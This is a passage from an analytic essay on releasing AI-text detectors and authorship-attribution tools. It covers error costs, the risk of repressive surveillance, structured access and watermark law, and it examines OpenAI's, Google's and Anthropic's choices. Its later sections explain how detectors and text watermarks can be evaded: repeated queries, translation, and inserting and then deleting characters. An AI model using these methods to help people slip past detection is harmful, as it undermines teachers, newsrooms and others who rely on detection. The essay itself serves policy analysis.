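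If a classifier is well calibrated on a collection of essays that is half machine-written, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that a machine wrote the essay. Where machines wrote 20% of the essays, the base-rate odds are 1 to 4, and the corrected probability is about 83%. Where they wrote 2%, it is about 28%. To reach a corrected probability of 95%, an essay would need an original score of about 98.7% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

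The cost rule therefore conflicts with equal treatment if the university corrects for each group's base rate. Students in the group that cheats more would be flagged on weaker evidence from their essays. This would prevent the most harm overall if all the estimates were right, but honest students in that group would be wrongly flagged more often. A university could reasonably use one base rate for everyone and accept somewhat worse results overall.

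### When correct flags do the harm

The rule assumes that a true flag does good. When a repressive agency looks for dissidents, a true flag is usually the worst result. If the agency runs a classifier on *N* people and acts on every flag, the harm is

*N*[*b* · TPR · *H*₁ + (1 − *b*) · FPR · *H*₂]

Here *b* is the share of people who are dissidents, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the average harms to a flagged dissident and a flagged bystander. Both terms in the formula are harms, so better accuracy can't turn the total into a benefit. The formula leaves out the harm to people who stop writing because they fear being flagged.

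Suppose each of the million posts has a different author and 1,000 of those authors are dissidents. With the usual error rates, the harm is 800*H*₁ + 9,990*H*₂. If a developer cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, the harm falls to 800*H*₁ + 999*H*₂, because the agency finds the same number of dissidents but wrongly flags about 9,000 fewer bystanders.

But few agencies could investigate 10,790 people. Suppose this one can manage 500 and picks them at random from those flagged. These figures are illustrations and don't describe any real agency:

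| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 10,790 | 1,799 |
| People investigated | 500 | 500 |
| Dissidents found | about 37 | about 222 |
| Bystanders investigated | about 463 | about 278 |

With the improved classifier, the agency investigates about 185 more dissidents and about 185 fewer bystanders. Total harm rises if investigation is worse for a dissident than for a bystander, as it probably is when the dissident goes to prison and the bystander goes home after questioning. If the agency punished everyone it investigated equally, the total would not change.

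The 1% classifier is nearly useless to this agency because its staff spend most of their time on the wrong people. Universities would welcome fewer false positives, but the same improvement makes the agency's staff six times as productive at finding dissidents. This gain would be smaller if the agency could already rank flagged people well, since it would then find more than 37 dissidents with the older classifier.

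### Counting only what release adds

A developer has to combine such different uses into one decision. For each likely user, the developer estimates the benefit minus the harm if the program comes out, and subtracts the same figure if it doesn't. The value of release is the sum of these differences:

value of release = sum over users of (value with release − value without release)

Each value should account for the chance that the user adopts the program. What a user could already do with existing tools appears in both terms of the subtraction, so it cancels out.

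Suppose a new authorship attribution program has a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1% for an existing tool, and both have a true positive rate of 80%. A university could use the program to find essays that someone else wrote for a student. If 20% of 10,000 essays a year are ghostwritten, both tools catch 1,600 of them, but the existing tool wrongly flags 80 honest essays and the new one flags 8. Suppose also that a flag leads only to a conversation, so a false flag is five times as bad as a missed case. Counting each caught case as one unit, the existing tool is worth 1,600 − 5 × 80 = 1,200 units a year and the new one 1,600 − 5 × 8 = 1,560. Because the existing tool is already available, releasing the new one adds only the difference, 360 units a year.

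The agency with 500 investigations would switch to the new program too. Suppose, in the same units, that investigating a dissident does 1,000 units of harm and investigating a bystander does 100. Release would then add about 167,000 units of harm, and more than 460 universities would have to adopt the program to offset it. If the agency had only a one in ten chance of getting the program to work, 47 universities would be enough. If the agency already had an equally good program, release would add no harm through this agency, and adoption by a single university could justify it. These numbers are all invented, but they suggest that what the agency already has may matter more than how accurate the new program is.

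Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a similar argument about language models that anyone can download. They call the added danger marginal risk, meaning the risk compared with existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps, which adapt easily to a classifier:

1. Specify who would misuse it, and how.
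2. Estimate the risk that exists without it.
3. Check which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what release would add.
5. Ask how hard the added risk would be to defend against.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and Bommasani found that existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. The marginal risk of attribution software is probably much lower in English, where good programs already exist, than in Uyghur.

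Benefits also need to be compared with what happens without a detector, because readers form suspicions anyway. The program in the admissions study did not screen essays with software, yet applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to get in. After the researchers adjusted for many other differences between applicants, the estimated penalty was 1.5 percentage points per AI-written essay. Five admissions officers also judged up to 100 essays each, half of them probably machine-written. Given one human and one machine essay at random, they would have rated the machine essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. Of the essays they suspected, GPTZero classified about 68% as AI.

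GPTZero can be wrong too, but most of the other 32% were probably human. A detector that replaced such guesses could reduce false suspicion even if it raised some false alarms, but it might not if officers only used it as another reason to suspect people.

The argument from added effect is weaker when many developers use it. Suppose ten groups each publish a small improvement, and each correctly says that its own adds little. Together, the improvements may turn a tool that finds 37 dissidents into one that finds 222. A developer should therefore also consider what would happen if everyone in the same position released their work. If a rival is about to publish the same program anyway, however, release only makes it available some months sooner, though developers can easily convince themselves that someone else was bound to publish it.

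### When the inputs are guesses

A very rough guess at how the harms compare can settle the decision, even though nobody can measure the harm to a dissident in missed essays. With the first threshold, the university's detector does more good than harm as long as a false flag is less than 20 times as bad as a missed fake. A university that puts the ratio between 2 and 10 can go ahead without choosing an exact number, and one that puts it above 50 should not. A university needs a more careful estimate only if its guess is near 20.

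Vickers and colleagues do this systematically. For each bar *t* that a reasonable person might choose, they compute the net benefit per case:

net benefit = true flags / *n* − (false flags / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where *n* is the number of cases. They compare the result with flagging everyone and with flagging no one. In their prostate example they thought most men's bars would lie between 10% and 40%, and using their statistical model to choose whom to biopsy beat both alternatives across that whole range. The doctors did not have to agree on a bar.

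Sometimes the range does matter. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify someone who will reoffend is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the police applied those ratios to a search for violent threats among the million posts. The minimum precision would be about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at 15, so a list of flags with a precision of 7% would meet only the lower minimum. The decision would then depend on an unsettled value judgment, and the police should say which ratio they used.

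The release example is less sensitive. If only ten universities wanted the program, the added harm would exceed the added benefit even if the developer had overestimated the harm by a factor of forty. But that conclusion would reverse if the agency already had an equally good program. The developer can do more to reduce that uncertainty, by finding out which tools are already available and testing them.

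### Agencies that don't mind false flags

The capacity example assumes that the agency wants to find dissidents, but some agencies may not care whom they punish. Elkan shows that if flagging an innocent person is no worse for the user than leaving them alone, and flagging a target is worthwhile, the user's best policy is to flag everyone. DeKay makes the same point about a jury that sees no loss in convicting the innocent. It would convict whatever the evidence, so the standard of proof would have no effect.

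The harm to bystanders still belongs in the developer's sum, because *H*₂ measures what happens to them whether or not the agency cares. But the agency's priorities do affect how it is likely to set the program. A developer can't assume that a high default threshold will protect anyone if the user can lower it, or that a warning about low precision will deter the agency.

How much a release helps an agency may depend on what the agency wants. An agency that only wants to frighten people can arrest them at random, so a better classifier helps it little. An agency that has few investigators and really wants to find its critics gains far more. The most dangerous user of an accurate classifier may therefore be a fairly competent agency that doesn't want to waste time on innocent people.

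### Uses that no benefit can offset

Some people would refuse to weigh the benefits against the harms at all. They may think it is wrong to help a government imprison its critics however many universities would benefit, just as a court may not convict an innocent person to deter others. The sum can't represent this view, because enough small benefits can outweigh any finite harm. For example, a minor convenience for millions of people could justify exposing a dissident.

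A developer who holds this view could first rule out any release likely to help expose dissidents, then weigh the benefits and harms of the remaining options. Jabarian and Imas similarly cap false positives before comparing detectors.

The difficulty is deciding what "likely" means. If any chance of repressive use were enough, the limit would forbid almost all software that processes text. If the chance had to be substantial, the developer would again have to estimate probabilities, though they would no longer have to assign a number to a dissident's freedom. The limit is clearest when a security service asks the developer for the program, since the developer can refuse, and much less clear when the developer publishes the code for everyone and the service may be one of thousands who download it.

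## Choosing who gets access and in what form

A developer who decides not to publish a classifier's code can still release the classifier in narrower ways. The table lists six forms of release, from most closed to most open. Vetted access means the developer approves each user, such as a researcher or a newsroom. The weights in the last row are the numbers a program learned in training. Anyone with both the code and the weights can run the program on their own computer.

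| Form of release | Evasion | Surveillance | Careless accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Evaders can't test their fakes | An agency has to build or steal its own | Nobody can misuse a flag, but people still guess |
| Findings without code | Evaders learn what to change | A skilled agency can rebuild it | Little direct effect |
| Vetted access | Evaders need someone else's account | The developer can turn an agency away | Depends on how approved users behave |
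| Hosted tool with limits | Repeated testing is slow | Mass searches are slow, but single searches aren't | The tool can refuse to judge weak cases |
| Public checker | Anyone can test until a fake passes | Easy unless the developer blocks bulk use | Anyone can accuse, and the accused can check too |
| Open code and weights | Evaders can test without limit | An agency can run it in secret | Users can remove every safeguard |

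A measure that reduces one of these problems may not reduce another. A limit on queries slows down a propagandist who is testing which version of a fake gets past a detector, but it doesn't stop a teacher from accusing a student on the basis of a single query. Evasion is a bigger worry with a fake-text detector, while surveillance is a bigger worry with an authorship attribution program.

### From no release to open code

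Keeping a classifier private protects best against evasion. It protects against surveillance only if a surveillance agency can't easily get something similar elsewhere, and it keeps outsiders from finding the classifier's faults. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya describe an example of such faults in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021). In Facebook's 2020 contest to detect deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos), one program came first on videos that Facebook had prepared, with an accuracy of about 83%. On videos from real users, its accuracy was about 57% and it came 905th, even though nobody had made those videos to fool a detector. A company that tested the program only on its own material could have deployed it without suspecting a problem.

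Several researchers who built tools for linking anonymous accounts published their findings without the code. This approach also keeps the program from some people who would use it well. Leibowicz and colleagues expect that only groups with their own engineers, data and computing power could rebuild a detector from a published description. A security service is more likely to have all three than a human rights group.

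Vetting users lets the developer refuse access to the security service. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, for a tool that looks for watermarks in images, audio and video, limited access to active journalists and professional verifiers with a company email address. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it excludes a freelance reporter with a Gmail account. It also does little to prevent careless accusations, because the developer learns who the users are but not what they will do with a flag. Adelphi University, for example, would pass almost any vetting, but it punished Orion Newby based on a detector's score.

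A public checker at least gives the accused the same kind of tool as the accuser. Newby's parents ran his essay through two other detectors, and the results helped his defence. If only approved institutions had been able to use detectors, he would have had no other scores to set against the university's.

Publishing the code and weights gives outsiders more access. Park and colleagues could compare 13 detectors on academic manuscripts because the detectors were public. Groups that dissidents trust could also use an open detector without sending anyone's writing to a company. However, the developer can never withdraw the program once it is public.

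### What a hosted tool can control

A hosted tool runs on the developer's servers. Users send it text and get back a verdict, so they can't change the rules. The developer can make the tool reject texts that are too short to judge, give no verdict when the evidence is weak, and hide the raw score from people who might treat it as a probability. The developer can also keep the threshold fixed. If someone finds that invisible characters push human writing over the threshold, the developer can fix it for every user at once.

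Rate limits mostly hinder evasion. According to Leibowicz and colleagues, someone with unlimited queries can beat a detector that is 99.9% accurate by trying, on average, 1,000 slightly different versions of the same fake. That figure assumes that each version has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through. Under the same assumption, the chance that at least one of *q* versions gets through is

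1 − 0.999^*q*

which is about 5% for 50 versions and 63% for 1,000. A limit of 50 queries per account would therefore help a good deal, but someone with twenty accounts would be back at 63%. In practice the versions aren't independent, and an evader who can see the score as well as the verdict can tell which changes help, so they may need far fewer tries.

A rate limit hinders surveillance only when it is done on a large scale. At 100 queries a day, an agency would need 27 years to search a million posts, but it could check thirty suspects to find who wrote a letter in a day. The developer might learn of this from the logs and close the account, but the agency would already have the name.

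Logs can also endanger the people the tool is meant to help, since an agency watching a human rights group would want to know which texts the group had checked. Developers can reduce this risk by storing less data. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, Google's public detector deletes each upload after returning the result, though a signature of the file remains for 24 hours, and Google bars bulk queries.

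All of these controls disappear once the weights are public. A user can read the raw score for a 20-word message, run a million queries without anyone noticing, and keep using the classifier after the developer has withdrawn it.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that developers should often let people use an AI system without giving them a copy. Software is both information, which people can read and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing the code provides both, so developers who want to share only the tool can run it as a hosted service.

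Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as a block on naming private individuals in an attribution program, and others are procedural, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around these rules by altering the system, for example by removing the block, or by building their own version. Shevlane gives Google's cloud image service as an early example. It recognised the faces of only a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use the feature.

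The main argument is that developers can't allow good uses and prevent bad ones just by choosing how much information to publish. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies, without the last piece of code needed to get text from it. Users either couldn't use the chatbot at all or found replacement code online and could then do whatever they liked with it. Published information also spreads beyond its first recipients, and developers can't recall it if they later regret publishing it.

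Shevlane describes ways to protect a copy on the user's own computer. A developer can encrypt the weights so that they work only with a secret key, or make the model so sensitive that retraining ruins it. These methods suit uses such as self-driving cars, which can't rely on an internet connection. For most other purposes, Shevlane expects them to be less secure than hosting, and the developer can't see what the user is doing.

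One objection is that this gives the companies that own the servers a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Publishing the code wouldn't share out that power, because it lets each person use the program but gives them no say over how others use it. People who already have power also often gain the most from a freely available tool, just as the police would still be the ones making arrests if anyone could buy handcuffs.

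That last point fits authorship attribution well, because a program that anyone can download is most useful to a government with files on many writers. Shevlane also suggests using structured access to refuse governments that want AI for political repression. A company can refuse a foreign government fairly easily, but it may not be able to refuse its own, and a developer in a repressive country probably couldn't refuse at all.

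### The detection dilemma

A developer who hosts a detector still has to decide how many people can use it. Leibowicz and colleagues describe a "detection dilemma": the more accessible a detector is, the easier it is to evade. They developed this argument with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work, through three one-hour workshops and a written review. It therefore rests more on informed judgement and invented characters than on experiments. The characters include a teenager who fakes videos of classmates, a propagandist who uses consumer apps, and the technical head of a state's secret propaganda unit.

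They then ask who could defeat a detector at each of five levels of exposure, from most to least open:

- *The trained model is public.* Anyone determined can hide the traces it looks for. A hobbyist may build the trick into free software, and then even the teenager can use it.
- *Anyone can query it without limit.* Determined people can submit variations until one passes.
- *The method is public but the weights aren't.* Only groups able to train their own copy can practise against it.
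- *Approved users can query it.* Only the state unit is a threat, for example by stealing a reporter's password.
- *One organisation uses it in secret.* Nobody can practise against it, but it still misses kinds of fake that it never learned to recognise.

Leibowicz and colleagues advise "goldilocks exposure", neither too open nor too closed. If developers share too little, fewer researchers will work on detection and most newsrooms will fall behind the people making fakes. The paper suggests giving the strongest detectors to a few trusted organisations and offering weaker hosted versions, with limits and monitoring, to a much larger group. A suspicious video that could do serious harm would go to a stronger detector. The best detectors should be used sparingly, because when a particular video is publicly called fake, its maker learns which fakes the detector can catch.

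The paper is about images and video, and the argument changes when the classifier identifies authors, because the person who wants to defeat it may be a dissident. With a public version, a dissident could check whether a draft still resembles their signed articles and rewrite it until the match disappears. So wide access helps both the dissident and the agency trying to identify them. The agency probably gains more, since the dissident can't rewrite posts already online and may not know which classifier the agency uses.

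### Newsrooms and rights groups without access

Restricting access to detectors also harms people. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, and WITNESS, which supports people who document human rights abuses on video, convened about 50 organisations to discuss access. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, point out that technology companies mostly build detectors while civil society groups mostly use them. Companies keep many of their tools to themselves, and the tools anyone can get are the easiest to defeat. A small newsroom in a poor country may therefore have only a weak detector, nobody trained to use it, and no contact at a company with a better one.

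They want "detection equity", a fair distribution of both the tools and the ability to use them. They don't ask companies to publish their best detectors. Detectors of different strengths would go to different users, and established organisations would train local groups and vouch for them. A reporter without access to a detector could send a suspicious file to an allied group that has access. The paper's term for this is escalation. Ovadya and Leibowicz helped write both papers, so the proposal is more an attempt to work within the dilemma than a rebuttal of it.

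Escalation is a good defence against careless accusation because someone with training sees the result before the reporter publishes anything. It works less well for breaking news, or when the allied group can't read the language. Stray and colleagues say the same arrangements would suit machine-written text. That is probably true of the training and vetting, but giving a Kazakh newsroom a detector that nobody has tested on Kazakh could do more harm than leaving it out.

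### Who should decide

It is still unsettled who chooses the users. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) asked a similar question about what researchers should publish in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*. Their example was a program that predicted prison terms from Chinese court records, which other researchers had presented at a leading language-technology conference in 2019. The records no longer contained first names, but surnames and places could still identify some defendants. The paper describing the program mentioned no ethical review. The conference's research integrity rules covered matters such as anonymity, duplicate submission and accuracy, so reviewers had no rule to apply if they thought the work might hurt people. The following year, the rules allowed reviewers to reject papers on ethical grounds.

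Leins and colleagues doubt that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, should act as an ethical gatekeeper or has the resources to do so. They raise the idea of a central register where others could examine new code and models for possible misuse. Each release could also come with a structured risk assessment and a plan for managing any risks found.

Leins and colleagues noted that algorithms faced no export controls like those applied to some biology research. When the virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make bird flu pass between ferrets, the Dutch government required him to apply for an export licence before publishing, and later granted it. Governments can also forbid a use outright, as France did when it made some algorithmic analysis of judges' decisions a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

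Each group that could decide who gets access has a weakness. Developers know the classifier best, but they want to publish it. Reviewers are more independent, but they see the work only when it is finished, and a developer whose paper they reject can post the code online the same day. Governments can enforce their decisions, but their rules do little to protect their own critics.

A shared gatekeeper might avoid some of these problems. Shevlane proposes a central service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide, by common standards, who may use which capabilities. It would also help university groups, which often can't afford to run a hosted tool for years. Leibowicz and colleagues prefer to have several civil society hubs vet the groups in their own networks, and a hub that vetted badly would lose access. They want the hubs to share access as widely as possible,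 but the threat of losing it could easily make a hub refuse groups it doesn't know.

Hubs seem the better choice for fake-text detectors because they are closer to the newsrooms and schools that will read the flags. Any shared service for authorship attribution is risky because a government that gained control of it, by hacking or court order, would get every developer's program at once, along with the records of everyone who had used them.

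### What the law now requires

EU law already settles part of this decision for detectors that read marks in AI-generated content. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their AI systems generate, and to ensure that others can detect the content as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

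The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Companies don't have to sign it. Those that do can rely on it to show that they obey the law, while others must prove that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

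Signatories must put a watermark in any free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They must also provide a free way to detect it, though companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is expensive to run. Signatories must normally give the general public access to the detector if the public may see the system's output.

The Code makes an exception for text, allowing companies to restrict the text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks and may give misleading results. These experts include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, and civil society groups. The restriction is mainly meant to prevent careless accusations, and it may last only until more reliable methods become standard.

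Several of the Code's other rules match the controls of a hosted tool. A company must delete submitted text immediately after checking it and may not use it for other purposes, with a few exceptions, such as preventing abuse. The results must show, as far as possible, whether they come from a watermark or another method. Companies must test their detectors on texts of various lengths and kinds and achieve "low error rates", but the Code gives no number.

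Withdrawing a detector is harder than withdrawing an ordinary hosted tool. A signatory may retire a detector only if it supplies a replacement that works at least as well and can still detect the old marks. A company that stops offering its own detector without replacing it must hand it to the authorities. This protects people who rely on the detector, but a company can't simply switch it off if teachers keep misreading the results.

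The Code also covers programs that look for signs of machine writing without relying on a watermark, such as Pangram and GPTZero. Companies may include one in their detection tools but don't have to, because Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider these programs mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Article 50(2) applies to companies that generate content, so it doesn't govern an independent developer's decision to release a detector, and it doesn't cover authorship attribution.

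California's AI Transparency Act also requires a detection tool. The state passed the law in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026. A company whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly users must give the public a free tool to check whether that system made or altered an image, video or audio recording. The requirement doesn't cover text, so a teacher in California can't use the law to demand a detector for chatbot essays.

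### Google's and Anthropic's text watermarks

Anthropic's watermark uses the many points in a text where two words would work equally well. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of describing weather as "cold and overcast" or "cold and grey". A model normally uses a random number to make such choices, but the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the key more often than chance would predict.

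In a simplified version, each choice is between two words, so a person writing without the model would pick the one that fits the key about as often as not. With 10 choices, about 17% of such texts would match the key at least 7 times by chance. With 100 choices, only about one in 25,000 would match it at least 70 times. Short texts are therefore poor evidence, as are texts that leave little choice of words, such as computer code.

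The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google built into its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and open-sourced that October, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Outsiders still can't use the code to check Gemini's text, because Google keeps its own key private. Unlike other detection methods, watermarking thus lets outsiders study the method while the company decides who may use the detector.

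Google has opened its detector to the public for everything except text. In May 2025 it announced that users could upload text, images, audio and video, and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list (Google's *SynthID Detector*). It opened the tool to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* now lists images, video and audio from Google and partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, but not text.

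Even developers who build on Gemini have had trouble finding out whether its text carries a watermark. One, who runs a small game company in the EU, asked on Google's developer forum (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*). The first person to answer said that the text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one, but later apologised and said that it did have one. A further reply said that no public or self-service tool could check text from Google's hosted models, and that Google was developing a text version of a service for business customers but had no release date. The reply did not mention any access for the experts to whom the Code promises it.

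According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, watermark their text worldwide, though six older ones may not do so reliably when a developer changes certain settings. The text detector is in private preview, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Organisations of the kinds listed in the Code can apply for it, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic's public checker reads only the signed labels that Claude attaches to files such as images. It runs in the browser, so files never leave the user's computer (Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*).

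This arrangement limits evasion fairly well. A student can still remove the mark by rewriting every word, or avoid it by using a model without one, but can't query the detector to learn how much rewriting is enough. It also carries little risk of surveillance. Police can apply for access, but the watermark contains nothing about the user and would show only that Claude had probably worked on a text. A log that linked each text to an account would be much more dangerous. The Code allows companies to keep logs as an extra way of recognising their output, but the logs may contain only the output, and companies must respect the protection of journalists' sources.

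Vetting organisations still leaves a risk of careless accusations, because universities are among those that can get access. Anthropic states that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. If a student writes an essay and has Claude translate it, a teacher could misread the flag as evidence that Claude wrote the essay.

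Checking text for several companies' watermarks increases the chance of a false positive. T. J. Thomson, a media researcher, told Information Age that each company's detector reads only its own watermark. If a teacher ran every essay through ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, a human-written essay would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false match. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is a readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, so that nobody has to run them all.

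An accused student will find a watermark harder to challenge than an ordinary detector's score. The student can't get a second opinion, because only the company has the key and Anthropic's list of eligible users doesn't include individual students. The Code does require companies to supply, on request, a digitally signed record of the result that includes the time and an identifier for the exact text. A student could use that record to confirm which text the university had checked and when, but would still have to explain what Claude had done to the text.

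## How OpenAI decided on its detectors, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published one detector's code and weights, put another on a public website and then withdrawn it, left a third unreleased, and given others only to approved users. It usually explained its reasons, so outsiders can check whether they are sound and whether OpenAI stuck to them.

### An open detector for GPT-2

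In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company released only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in stages, and in November OpenAI published the full model together with a detector. OpenAI built the detector by training RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. Anyone could download the detector's code and weights.

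OpenAI's report on these decisions, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), put the detector's accuracy at about 95% on text from the full GPT-2 model. Solaiman and colleagues thought this was too low to rely on the detector alone, and advised combining it with metadata, human judgement and public education. They were right to be cautious, because if the detector misclassified 5% of human text and 5% of GPT-2 text, and GPT-2 had written one post in a hundred, people would have written about five out of six flagged posts.

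OpenAI published its GPT-2 detector to support research on detection, which it expected to get harder as models grew. It accepted that publication would also help people evade the detector. The added danger was small because GPT-2 was public too, so anyone who wanted a detector to practise against could have trained one on text they generated with GPT-2.

The drawback, which appeared later, was that OpenAI couldn't recall the detector, and people kept running it on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. In tests by Chambers and Kelley and by Park and colleagues, it rarely flagged Reddit posts but flagged nearly all academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. A teacher who tried it on a few forum posts wouldn't learn how badly it does on academic prose.

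### The 2023 classifier and its withdrawal

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a new public AI-text detector on its website. It later explained why in a case study for the Partnership on AI, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image*. Teachers and others had been asking how to detect machine-written text, and other detectors were circulating without clear information about their limits. OpenAI wanted to offer an imperfect tool with an honest account of what such tools can't do.

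OpenAI reported in the announcement that, on a set of difficult English texts, the classifier labeled 26% of the machine-written ones and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written". It also said that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, worked much worse in languages other than English, and could miss machine text that someone had edited. OpenAI told users not to base decisions mainly on it.

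Suppose a teacher had run it on 100 essays, 20 of them machine-written, and it made errors at those rates:

true flags = 20 × 0.26 = 5.2

false flags = 80 × 0.09 = 7.2

The teacher would have got about 12 flags, 5 on machine-written essays and 7 on human-written ones, for a precision of 42%. Acting on every flag would have done more harm than good, even if a false accusation were no worse than a missed fake. Precision would have reached 95% only in a class where machines wrote about 87% of the essays, and the teacher would have had little need for a detector there. The absence of a flag was also weak evidence that a student had written the essay. Machines would have written 15 of the roughly 88 unflagged essays, or 17%, compared with 20% of all the essays.

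OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July, citing its low rate of accuracy in a notice on its website. In the case study, OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the tool because it was worried that people relied on it for serious decisions, even though OpenAI had clearly stated the tool's limits. It concluded that users may ignore such limits and come away with false confidence.

The second reason explains the timing better. OpenAI had measured the error rates before release and published them in January, so by July it had learned less about the classifier's accuracy than about how people used it and what harm a flag might do. A warning on the website also does not help an accused student, who may never see it. Releasing a weak detector to teach people that detectors are weak was risky from the start, since many of them probably trusted it more because it came from the makers of ChatGPT.

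Because the classifier ran on OpenAI's servers, the company could switch it off after six months, which it could not do with the GPT-2 detector.

### An image classifier for approved testers

OpenAI applied the lesson to images first. In the case study, OpenAI compared three ways to show that an image came from its generator, DALL·E 3. Metadata, which is information stored in the image file, lets anyone check the origin, but a screenshot removes it. OpenAI thought a determined person could fairly easily defeat the invisible watermarks available at the time. A classifier that recognised DALL·E's images from the picture itself would still work on screenshots and cropped copies, but OpenAI would have to decide who could use it.

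OpenAI chose the image classifier and announced it in October 2023. In early internal tests, it was over 99% accurate on unaltered images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression. These figures were far better than the text classifier's, yet OpenAI gave the image classifier to far fewer people because it worried more about overconfidence than about the error rate. It would not release the classifier widely until the benefits were "significantly greater than the risk of over-confidence", and it admitted that it didn't know how it would tell when that was true.

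The case study also criticized the Partnership on AI's guidelines for not specifying who should have access to such a tool, though it mentioned the coalition's related proposals on access by Stray and colleagues. OpenAI settled on something close to those proposals. In May 2024 it invited applications from a first group of testers, including research labs and research-based journalism nonprofits, according to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It wanted them to find out how well the classifier worked outside the company and what problems came up in real use.

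By then OpenAI had more detailed figures. The classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images. It also flagged between 5% and 10% of images from other companies' generators. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 images: 100 from DALL·E 3, 100 from other generators and 800 photographs. The classifier would flag about 98 of the DALL·E 3 images, 5 to 10 of the other AI images and fewer than 4 photographs. Nearly every flagged image would be AI-generated, but the newsroom would miss more than 90 AI images if it treated every unflagged image as real. Approved testers are more likely than the general public to remember that the classifier was built to detect only OpenAI's images.

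### How a text watermark works

A text watermark avoids much of this guesswork, and OpenAI hired a researcher to work on one in 2022. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes the best-known published method. It shows the general principle, though OpenAI's own method may differ.

Before the model writes each token, the program uses the preceding text to divide the possible tokens at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the score of every green token slightly, so the model picks green tokens more often but still picks a red one when only that one fits.

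A detector that knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If each list holds half the tokens, a person writing *n* tokens will hit the green list about *n*/2 times. The detector measures how far the actual count, *G*, lies above that:

*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) / (√*n* / 2)

In a passage of 200 tokens, a human writer would average 100 green ones and reach 117 slightly less than 1% of the time. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would therefore flag passages with at least 117. If the watermark makes the model choose green tokens 61% of the time, its 200-token passages will average 122 green ones, and about four in five will reach 117.

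### Why OpenAI held its text watermark back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, from inside sources and documents, that OpenAI had kept such a watermark ready for about a year. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), the method was said to be 99.9% effective with enough text, and releasing it was supposedly "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI responded by updating its May post with its reasons for waiting.

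One reason was that users could evade the watermark. OpenAI said it survived local changes such as paraphrasing but not changes to the whole text. Translation replaces every word, and rewording by another model can too. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words, then delete the characters. In the green-list method, this works because the model chose each word from a list based on the special character before it. Once the characters are gone, the detector bases each list on the preceding word instead, and the text matches those lists only by chance.

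OpenAI concluded that bad actors could get around the watermark with little effort. That is a strong objection if the aim is to catch a propaganda agency, but a weaker one if the aim is to catch students who paste in essays, since many would never bother to evade the watermark. A few popular guides on how to do so could change that.

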